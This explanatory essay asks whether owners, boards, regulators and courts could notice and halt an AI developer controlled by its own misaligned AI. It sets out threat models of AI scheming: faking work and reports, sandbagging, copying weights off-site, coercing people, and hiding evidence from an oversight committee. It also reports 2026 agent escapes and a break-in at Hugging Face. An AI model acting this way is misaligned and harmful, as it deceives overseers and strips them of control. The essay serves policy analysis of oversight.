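# Could owners, investors, boards and regulators stop an AI developer that its own AI had taken over?

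## The scenario and the outsiders who could stop it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, calls such companies frontier developers. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the owner can run as many copies at once as its computers allow. A copy that works through long tasks by itself, opening files and running programs, is called an agent. Frontier developers sell the public access to their models. They also use those models, and newer ones, internally.

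Some arguments about AI catastrophe start with a developer that hands most of its research, coding and monitoring to thousands of copies of its best model. The model turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The copies write the code that trains the next model, review one another's changes, watch the logs and draft the summaries that managers read, so very little prevents them from steering the company toward their own aims. The company still ships products and pays salaries. Such a company is an AI-dominated developer, one whose AI systems in effect steer its research, code, security and reporting, although people still hold the formal posts. No known company fits the description. If one did, stopping it might fall to people who do not run it from day to day, and they would first have to find out that its AI had taken over.

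*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes one way an AI could take over its developer. The company's staff unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, to automate AI research, perhaps replacing safety researchers too. The system gathers access and computing power through this work. It doesn't need to break in, because the company grants it access to do the job.

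### Internal deployment

The scenario takes place during internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Companies have their most advanced systems in internal use before anyone outside has access. Stix and colleagues expect companies never to release a growing number of these systems, because automating the work of AI researchers, their scarcest labour, could give the leading company a widening advantage that it would rather not share.

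The model a company uses internally can also differ a lot from the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal system may have permission on the company's servers to change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

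Testing a model just before release does nothing about the risks of using it inside the company before then. The evaluation group METR made this point in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, warning that misaligned agents in internal use could sabotage research, copy their own weights off the company's hardware, and gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion.

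Outsiders would have little information to act on. A public product generates complaints, press coverage and independent research whether or not its maker wants them, but a purely internal system generates none of these. Kwon and Casper observe that information about an internal system gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. A regulator would then need information to know where to investigate, but could compel the company to provide it only by investigating.

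### How much of the work AI already does

The most recent figures on research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI grouped research tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated the share its agents finished without human help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these numbers, along with OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to greater ability alone.

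Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents scoring 79% at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The 79% figure is more relevant to the scenario, because people monitor training runs partly to catch a model misbehaving. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

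An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), gives some grounds for that view. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June it had used fewer agent-workdays than human ones. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, people still decided whether to scale, pause or release a system, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

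Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The latest figure is 90%, from the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an October article on Anthropic's filing to go public. But Kwon and Casper, writing in January, had already quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the share of internal code at about 90%, so the figures must depend a good deal on what is counted. A second Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

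AI has also begun to do some of the safety research. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

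The shift also extends beyond research staff. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This figure measures the amount of text, which is little indication of how much of the work the AI did. But legal staff commonly contribute to what a company tells regulators and investors.

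All these figures measure AI's share of the work, not whether the company has lost control. A company could let AI write all its code and stay in charge if people chose the goals and could check and reverse the results. It could also lose control at a much lower share if AI's work included the monitoring. AI also does some of the measuring. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI used an AI classifier for the success rates in its September report. Neither company has given any reason to think its grader is wrong, but readers of these figures already rely partly on AI to judge how well AI performs.

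### What the managers know

How much an outsider could see depends heavily on the state of the managers, and the scenario comes in three versions.

The managers may be deceived, in which case they would believe the reports they get and sincerely repeat them, even under oath. Employees would have no worried memos to leak and nothing to tell a journalist, and an investigator who interviewed staff and read board papers would be reassured. Any evidence would be technical, such as computing power that the listed experiments do not account for, code that does something its description omits, or data leaving the network at odd hours.

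Or the managers may suspect something and go along with it. They have seen results they cannot explain, but they would lose too much by stopping. In a hypothetical survey within OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep its coding agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate AI research and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. This version resembles ordinary corporate wrongdoing and leaves the same traces, such as overruled warnings, a loosened safety threshold, or a resignation that nobody fully explains.

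In the last version, the managers know about the takeover and want to stop it, but cannot enforce their orders. They shut down a cluster of machines and the same jobs reappear elsewhere, or they cancel an access key and the agents turn out to have others. Outsiders might hear of this quickly, since the managers have every reason to call for help, unless the AI controls their communications or can threaten them. Outsiders would see a mismatch between what management announces and what the company does, such as a system that keeps running after the chief executive has said it is off.

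A company could pass through more than one of these states. Its managers might be deceived at first, then become suspicious but hesitate for months, and find when they act that their orders no longer work.

### The outside checks

An outside check is a person or body that does not run the company day to day but can demand information from it or force it to change course. This includes non-executive directors, who sit on the board but have no management job. The table shows the usual arrangement, though some companies and laws differ.

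| Outside check | Where its information comes from | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Public filings and results, which the company prepares | Can vote on directors and some major decisions, and can sue; cannot direct operations |
| Lenders and new investors | Offering documents, plus whatever they negotiate to see before they pay | Little directly; can refuse money, and lenders can enforce the terms of a loan |
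| Directors | Management's reports, and any records or staff they ask for | Can dismiss the chief executive, stop a project or open an inquiry |
| External auditors | The company's records and its managers' answers | Nothing; can refuse to approve the accounts, or resign |
| Regulators | Reports the company must file, complaints, whistleblowers, sometimes documents on demand | Depends on the law: fines, demands for information, in some cases limits on a product |
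| Courts | Evidence from the parties, including internal documents that one side forces the other to produce | Can order the company to act or stop, to hand over records or to pay damages, once somebody sues |

Most of the information in the middle column comes from the company itself. Anthropic, for example, told investors in October 2026 that its risks include AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Shareholders therefore know of the danger in general terms, but have only the company's word on whether it has happened. The cover of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. AI regulators can check little more.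 Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification.

The right-hand column can shrink as well. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of its board. On matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders could lose even if they all agreed that something had gone wrong. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. New investors have a different problem, because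 Anthropic may not need their money. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, although it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

### Noticing and halting

An outside check must learn that people have lost control and then make the company stop. These tasks require different powers, and few bodies have both. An auditor may notice strange spending but can only refuse to sign off. A court can order a shutdown, but only after somebody brings a case. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, seeking a court order requiring safeguards. That is milder than a shutdown order, and the state could sue only because it had learned of the escapes.

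Which of the two tasks is harder, noticing the takeover or stopping it, depends on the version of the scenario. If the AI has deceived the managers, noticing is harder, because most of them would presumably help once they saw proof. If the managers have gone along with the AI, they leave more evidence, but they would fight an order with lawyers and delay. If the managers have lost control, somebody outside may well know within days, but an order to the company would reach people who cannot carry it out. Whoever wants a halt would then have to act on things the company's software cannot reach, such as the electricity supply to a data centre.

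A narrow restriction can halt little of a company's work, even when the company is willing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI saw early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Researchers were putting spare machines to ordinary use, and nobody was resisting the restriction. This suggests that an order aimed at one model would leave most of a developer's activity running, including anything its other AI systems were doing.

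Both tasks also have a deadline. Stopping the company stops the AI as long as the AI acts only through the company's own machines and staff. Once copies of the weights are running on other people's computers, or the AI has money and human allies elsewhere, it carries on even if a board or a judge closes the developer down. Let N be the time from the loss of control until an outsider learns of it, H the time from then until a halt takes effect, and S the time from the loss of control until the AI's control spreads beyond the company. The check succeeds only if N + H < S.

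Nobody has a good estimate of S, but N and H are easier to think about. Under SB 53, developers submit summaries of internal use every quarter, so if a regulator relied on those alone, N could be up to about three months even if the company reported everything truthfully. H can be short when managers cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI chose to temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. If managers resist, H includes the time it takes to resolve the boardroom fight or lawsuit.

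## The case that owners, markets and regulators would catch it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects owners to keep control of AI in much the way they keep control of companies now. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he considers an AI that runs a firm and stops answering to investors, and grants that it might do substantial damage before they could cut off its supplies. But human managers sometimes defy owners too, in what he calls coups, and he thinks the usual defences against coups are good enough.

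Investors would also bear most of the loss, so they have a strong reason to watch what they own, and everyone else has less reason to worry. As Hanson puts it to other owners, "I'm not especially threatened by your losing control of yours". Cars and nuclear plants, however, can hurt bystanders, so for these he relies on liability insurance to cover the victims' losses. Customers also keep watch. A taxi firm would soon notice if its scheduling AI stopped sending taxis to waiting passengers, and would replace it.

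### Why Hanson expects control to hold

Hanson gave a fuller version in *AI Risk, Again* (2023). He notes that leaders of organisations already enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call such gains rents, and Hanson uses them as a rough measure of how badly control fails. Rents are larger at non-profits and publicly held companies than at privately held ones, which counts against the optimistic view of Anthropic, since it filed to go public in October 2026. But Hanson argues that competition between organisations keeps rents tolerable, even though a large organisation is in effect far more intelligent than any one person.

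AI could make this worse, because humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs running future ventures, and culturally more distant from them than from human managers. Hanson allows that rents might double or quadruple, but thinks an economy growing much faster than today's could afford even that. In his view, some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but people as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

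Hanson's main opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, denies that ventures would stay small. He describes an AI that makes one enormous discovery and quickly grows more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which both men call "foom". Hanson objects that foom would require many unlikely things to happen together. The venture must keep its discovery from every rival while the system grows. The system must solve the coordination problems that come with its vast size, and it must have plans of its own, unlike a mere tool. Its behaviour, though well tested, must also become almost wholly misaligned. Hanson expects the economy's next great acceleration to last about a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal a problem. S, the time before the AI's control spreads beyond the company, would then last years.

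Hanson bases this on the history of invention. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he gave the example of locomotives, the best of which have improved in speed and efficiency mostly in small steps since about 1800. If AI improves in the same way, weak misaligned systems should come before strong ones, and owners should catch the weak ones while they are still clumsy. Hanson also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, given how much of OpenAI's research work agents already do. But the argument about early warnings can still hold if progress is fast, as long as it is gradual.

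Gradual progress may not be enough either. A comment on LessWrong's linkpost of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* pointed out that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects gradual progress and still worries about AI coups. Hanson himself says that testing could fail, even without great speed, if the system hides its intentions from its owners before it grows. He finds the whole foom story far-fetched, but an AI can hide its intentions without a foom, as it does in the version of the takeover where the managers are deceived.

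### What economics says about clever agents

Hanson bases his confidence that losses would stay modest on principal-agent theory. Economists use this theory to study how a principal can control an agent who acts on the principal's behalf and knows more about the work.

Suppose a homeowner wants a roof repair that is worth $200 to her. It will cost the builder either $60 or $100, with equal chances, and only the builder knows which. If she knew the cost, she could offer that amount. Since she doesn't, her best offer is $100, which the builder will accept in either case, leaving her $100 better off. An offer of $60 would gain her $140, but the builder would accept it only half the time. When the true cost is $60, the builder keeps an extra $40. This extra payment, which she makes because she knows less than the builder, is called an agency rent.

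A cleverer builder could not get more than $40 out of her, because agents in these models already reason perfectly and their rent depends on what they can hide. The rent is also capped, because she would leave the roof alone rather than pay more than $200. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson wrote that this large literature has not found that smarter agents cause bigger problems, other things being equal. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off choosing a more capable person.

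Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, replied that the reassuring results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The homeowner knows everything the builder could do, and most of the models assume the same of the principal. They therefore leave out the case that worries people about AI, in which the agent has a catastrophic option that the principal has never thought of. The models also rarely make the principal less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that did, after an extensive search and conversations with several specialists.

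The models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had made this objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can stop them. Carlier and Davidson give the point less weight. They expect contracts to hold while AIs are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AIs help to enforce them. They also think people would quickly notice unenforceable contracts and stop using AI. One commenter called that last claim debatable, and it does assume much of what the optimists need to prove.

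Rents can also be too narrow a measure. Hanson had criticised Christiano's scenario, but Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that it needed only ordinary rents, which AI systems would accumulate and later turn into influence. The theory measures how much an agent extracts, but not the harm the agent could then do with it, such as buying a gun and shooting the principal. For an AI inside a developer, the rent would probably be computing power rather than wages.

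Hanson answered that critics can accuse any theory of resting on assumptions, and that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do. He had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with whoever says AI is radically different, and that claim still stands. Nobody has shown from these models that intelligence alone makes an agent ruinous, and competition might keep AI agents' rents low, since a rival agent is cheap to copy. But the models don't guarantee that losses are limited when their conditions don't hold. The homeowner's losses were limited because she could refuse the deal and the builder had no other way to hurt her.

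Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to control includes actions hidden from the principal and other agents, and easy coordination between agents. An AI-dominated developer would plausibly have both problems, with thousands of copies of one model reviewing one another's work. Recent authors still find agency theory useful. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several kinds of AI scheming under other names. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) also starts from it, but warns that its standard remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

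### Making companies pay for near misses

If failed takeovers are likely to come before a successful one, the law could make companies pay for the failures. Hanson proposed this in *Foom Liability* as a policy that would cost little if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large. He expects many near misses for each complete takeover, because so much has to go right for the AI. For example, an AI might fail to hide its plans, or break free of its owners but be unable to do much harm. There might be nobody left to sue after the worst case, but owners who faced heavy damages for near misses would work to prevent them, and the same precautions would make the worst case less likely.

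The proposal combines several existing legal devices. Under strict liability, which applies to dynamite and pet tigers, owners pay for harm however careful they were, so courts need not decide how much care was enough. Punitive damages, paid on top of the harm itself, make up for the cases that escape any penalty. And because the total could exceed a company's wealth, the company would have to carry insurance. The damages D would be

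D = (m + h) × f^k

where h is the harm to the victims, m (above zero) and f (above one) are numbers for lawmakers to choose, and k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions concern the AI: it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing greatly in its values, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

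The exponent makes the damages rise steeply. If m is $10 million, f is 3, and an AI does $1 million of harm, the company would owe $99 million with two of the conditions present and about $8 billion with six. Even Yudkowsky said that if such a regime "were enforced worldwide", he "could see it actually helping".

Others have proposed variants. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues for changing tort law to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. In a post also titled *Foom Liability*, a supporter of Hanson's idea proposes making the most ambitious developers insure against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, because whoever bears the cost has more reason than a politician to study the risk carefully.

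An insurer of that kind might do more to expose a takeover than the damages would. It would have its own money at stake and could refuse to cover a company that would not allow an inspection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurance can make businesses safer, as firms adopt better practices to get lower premiums and those practices become industry standards. But as its title indicates, insurers have been pulling back from AI. The law also supplies little of the pressure that Hanson wants. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

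Hanson's formula also works only when there is a victim. If a company caught a takeover attempt on its own servers, nobody outside the company would have a loss to sue over. Even if there were a victim, the company might be the only one who knew how close the incident had come to disaster, and it could save billions by blaming an ordinary software fault.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Hanson relies mainly on owners and competitors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the institutions that decide whether to use AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because organisations must change how they work before they benefit from it and are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, an AI's power depends on what people let it control, however capable it is. A system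 would also have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it a major one, and many of its faults would show up in those minor jobs.

One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

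This example supports the optimists' case, because the hospitals could check the tool's predictions against their own patients' outcomes without relying on Epic's tests. But it also shows how misleading a developer's own tests can be, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. And an AI used only inside its developer is never checked independently in this way.

Slow adoption also protects least at AI developers, which have adopted AI quickly. Anthropic already relies on Claude for most of its code. But if banks, power companies and armies are slow to hand control to AI, a misaligned system that has captured its developer will find it harder to extend its reach, which lengthens S.

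### What the optimistic view needs

These checks work only if outsiders have signals that the AI does not control. Hanson debated this with critics in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He argued that an AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it was not yet superintelligent then. One critic replied that developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous. Hanson answered that nearly every business tracks its revenue in detail and would notice if unhappy customers were leaving. The critic did not expect a misaligned AI to behave badly enough to reduce revenue before its takeover had succeeded.

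The critic's argument is stronger. Falling revenue would expose an AI that neglected its work, but an AI with long-term aims would have good reason to do the work well. A more useful signal would be one that good work does not mask, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use.

The optimistic case also depends on failed attempts coming early and being visible from outside. Some AI incidents do become public. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses several from 2026, including ones that involved the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, the software repository RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. Each of these three involved an outside organisation that might notice something wrong. But the institute warns that similar incidents could go unreported, because the EU's reporting duty has important limits. An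 AI that could judge its own chances might also wait until it was likely to succeed, and then most of the visible failures would come from weaker or more reckless systems. Those failures would still be useful warnings if people took them to apply to stronger systems too.

Whoever receives the bad news also has to act on it. Hanson's critic imagined a developer whose safeguards automatically halt a training run. The staff test the half-trained model, find nothing obviously wrong and see that it is better than any earlier model, so management decides to keep going. Competition, which Hanson counts as a check, makes this more likely, because rivals gain while a company is stopped. Carlier and Davidson add in a footnote that under enough competitive pressure a developer might rationally hand work to an AI despite a significant risk of catastrophe, even though humanity would be worse off. Hanson's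 claim that owners will guard their own property is strongest when the owners bear most of the loss, which they would not if a takeover spread beyond the company.

OpenAI shut down its training service in July 2026 without an outsider having to force it, which is some evidence for the optimists' view. But the shutdown was temporary, and giving up its best model would have been a much bigger loss for the company.

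## The case that outsiders would see only what the AI showed them

Hanson expects a misaligned AI to give itself away while it is still clumsy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks it might instead behave well for as long as it needs to. He explained how in his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), most of which assumes an AI no smarter than a capable person.

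The danger comes from how many copies of the AI a developer could run. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that one copy would then need 10^14 per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel. The developer might struggle to find useful work for so many, but a few thousand copies in the right jobs would be enough to steer one company.

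In Karnofsky's story the copies are "mostly waiting". They do their jobs well, and the company makes money and runs more of them. They also look for security holes in the company's servers, which let them create what he calls "fakery". Managers see every copy working hard on profitable projects, while some copies use the machines for their own planning or send money to outside bank accounts. Human allies, whom the AI has persuaded, deceived or threatened, buy property and rent servers for it. Because people officially own the property, the authorities would find it hard to detect what it is for.

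Karnofsky claims less about owners and governments than his title suggests. He sets aside why AIs would want to attack. He expects some warning signs, such as an occasional AI caught stealing or lying. He also grants that if the AIs' plan became obvious while most of the servers were still in a few places, people could shut those places down. A halt would therefore work for a while, if somebody knew it was needed. He says almost nothing about boards, auditors or lenders, though he does say that an AI might threaten chief executives and political leaders into cooperating.

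In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Safety researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but probably nothing convincing if it had never misbehaved. Karnofsky still put the odds of things going well at roughly even.

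### Owners with more wealth and less control

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) first describes how people could lose control without any AI plotting against them. Machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. Success is harder to measure when the goal is to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Christiano also contrasts increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their effective control over resources. An investor in an AI-dominated developer could easily have only the paper wealth.

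In Christiano's scenario, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Law enforcement aims for fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security, and ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Lawmakers pass laws that seem to address real problems, while people become less able to perceive those problems. For a time people notice these failures and choose better metrics, but that job later becomes too complex for them, and they hand it to systems that also pursue something easy to measure.

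Christiano then describes a more dangerous kind of system, which seeks influence for its own sake. It scores well in training because good scores bring influence. A developer that gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest also rewards them for seeming honest. Catching such a system requires a monitor with information the system lacks, and once AI can outthink people, the monitor has to be an AI too, which could be corrupted in the same way. Eventually, military leaders might issue an order and find that it has no effect. Christiano was mostly writing about society at large, but he said that essentially the same problems would occur inside a single AI lab if progress were fast enough.

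### Companies that outrun their boards

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story in which companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that automate less fall behind. Soon the most automated companies, in fields such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade mainly with one another and need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls these companies a production web.

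The people with formal power then lose control of the companies. The companies pay one another in digital currencies that leave no ordinary records, so auditors learn little. Nobody can make a good legal case against them, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers and the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods. Their board members are overwhelmed and cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. In another version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports on spending, but some countries attract the companies by asking for less, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or decline. Some people eventually ask for a shutdown, but governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

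Critch argues that competition would produce this outcome whichever companies took part, so stopping one of them might change little. His story therefore doesn't fully fit the case of a single captured developer, which one board could in principle stop. But it shows how directors might lose control without anybody deceiving them. A board could tell its AI to stop checking in because the meetings slowed the company down, and everything the AI did afterwards would follow from the board's own instruction.

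Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this kind of reasoning to states. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaced people in these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want.

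In the milder version of this scenario, shareholders may keep drawing income from a booming economy while AI makes a growing share of the decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers. Investors speed this up by moving money to companies that rely less on people, and a company that insists on close human oversight risks becoming uncompetitive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government to those of countries that depend on oil revenue and so have less need to answer to their citizens. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would presumably hesitate to close one. Its oversight boards might remain but struggle to control the AI systems that carried out policy.

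This danger differs from a hidden takeover in that it doesn't require an AI that seeks power, but it matters here because it would weaken the outsiders. However, it would take time, and most governments still rely heavily on taxes from their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI.

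### A leak and a divided committee

In most of these stories, outsiders find out too late, if at all. They find out much sooner in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast in which OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, also handles the company's cybersecurity. An older model detects that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but the safety researchers put them together in a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

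In the AI 2027 scenario, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of the company's AI, Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. A later model then works out what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure it never appears.

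The vote is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how a real committee would decide. The story also has an alternative ending, which branches off at the same decision, in which the company slows down and people stay in control. Still, a leak could plausibly start an argument without settling it, particularly if all the evidence were circumstantial.

### The argument in four premises

Karnofsky, Christiano, Critch and Kulveit differ on a good deal, including whether the AI needs a plan. As far as outside checks are concerned, their reasoning comes down to this:

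1. Outsiders learn about the company mainly from reports that its AI writes, checks or can alter.
2. Good results make outsiders less suspicious, and a patient AI can supply good results.
3. Once outsiders do become suspicious, they act slowly compared with the AI.
4. Rivalry makes a halt costly, so the people who could order one want strong evidence first.
5. Therefore, outsiders will probably fail to notice in time, or notice and fail to stop the company in time.

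Hidden information and good results lengthen the time outsiders take to notice the takeover (N), and slow institutions and rivalry lengthen the time they take to halt the developer (H). But the premises don't establish how long it takes for the AI's control to spread beyond the company (S). If S is as long as Hanson thinks, outsiders could be quite slow and still stop the developer.

### Whether everything passes through the AI

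Outsiders can learn some things without a developer telling them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agent was its own. The public therefore heard first from the victim, which did not need OpenAI's reports to know about the break-in.

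Outsiders depended much more on OpenAI to find out what had happened inside the company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they noted where it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) listed matters that the company still had not disclosed. Outside testing before a release has similar limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that such testing achieves little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them.

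The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that outsiders know only what the AI tells them, because they can find out for themselves what an AI does to them. They learn very little that way about what it does inside its developer. If an AI took Karnofsky's "do nothing" approach, there would be no victim who could make its actions public.

### What a clean record proves

In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky imagines an executive whose chart shows worrying incidents becoming rarer as models improve. The executive concludes that a big enough model would have none. A colleague replies that the models may just be getting better at not being caught. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while rivals were caught doping, but had hidden his own doping better.

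A clean record should still reassure people somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer's AI is sound, a 10% chance that it is misaligned and clumsy, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and patient. A sound or patient AI has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a visible incident, and a clumsy one has a 10% chance. After a clean year, the chance that the AI is misaligned falls from 20% to about 12%, but the chance that it is misaligned and patient rises slightly, from 10% to about 11%. The investor is right to feel safer, but the clean year doesn't help distinguish a sound AI from a patient one, because both were equally likely to produce it.

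How much this matters depends on how common patient AIs are. Christiano sees some hope in the fact that developers train a model by gradually modifying versions that already work, so they may get one that does roughly the right thing before any version is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not patient. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot but thought it might be the last. Christiano had argued in 2019 that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

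### Slow institutions and costly halts

The pessimists disagree about how fast the AI would move. In Karnofsky's stumbling story, by the time people have diagnosed one incident, developers have already greatly improved the AI behind it. The real agent at OpenAI was loose on the internet for more than four days, according to the congressional letter. A regulator relying on quarterly summaries could have done nothing in that time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a much more gradual change, which would leave time for elections, lawsuits and new laws. A pessimist can't simply combine the speed of Karnofsky's story with the lack of any clear alarm in Kulveit's.

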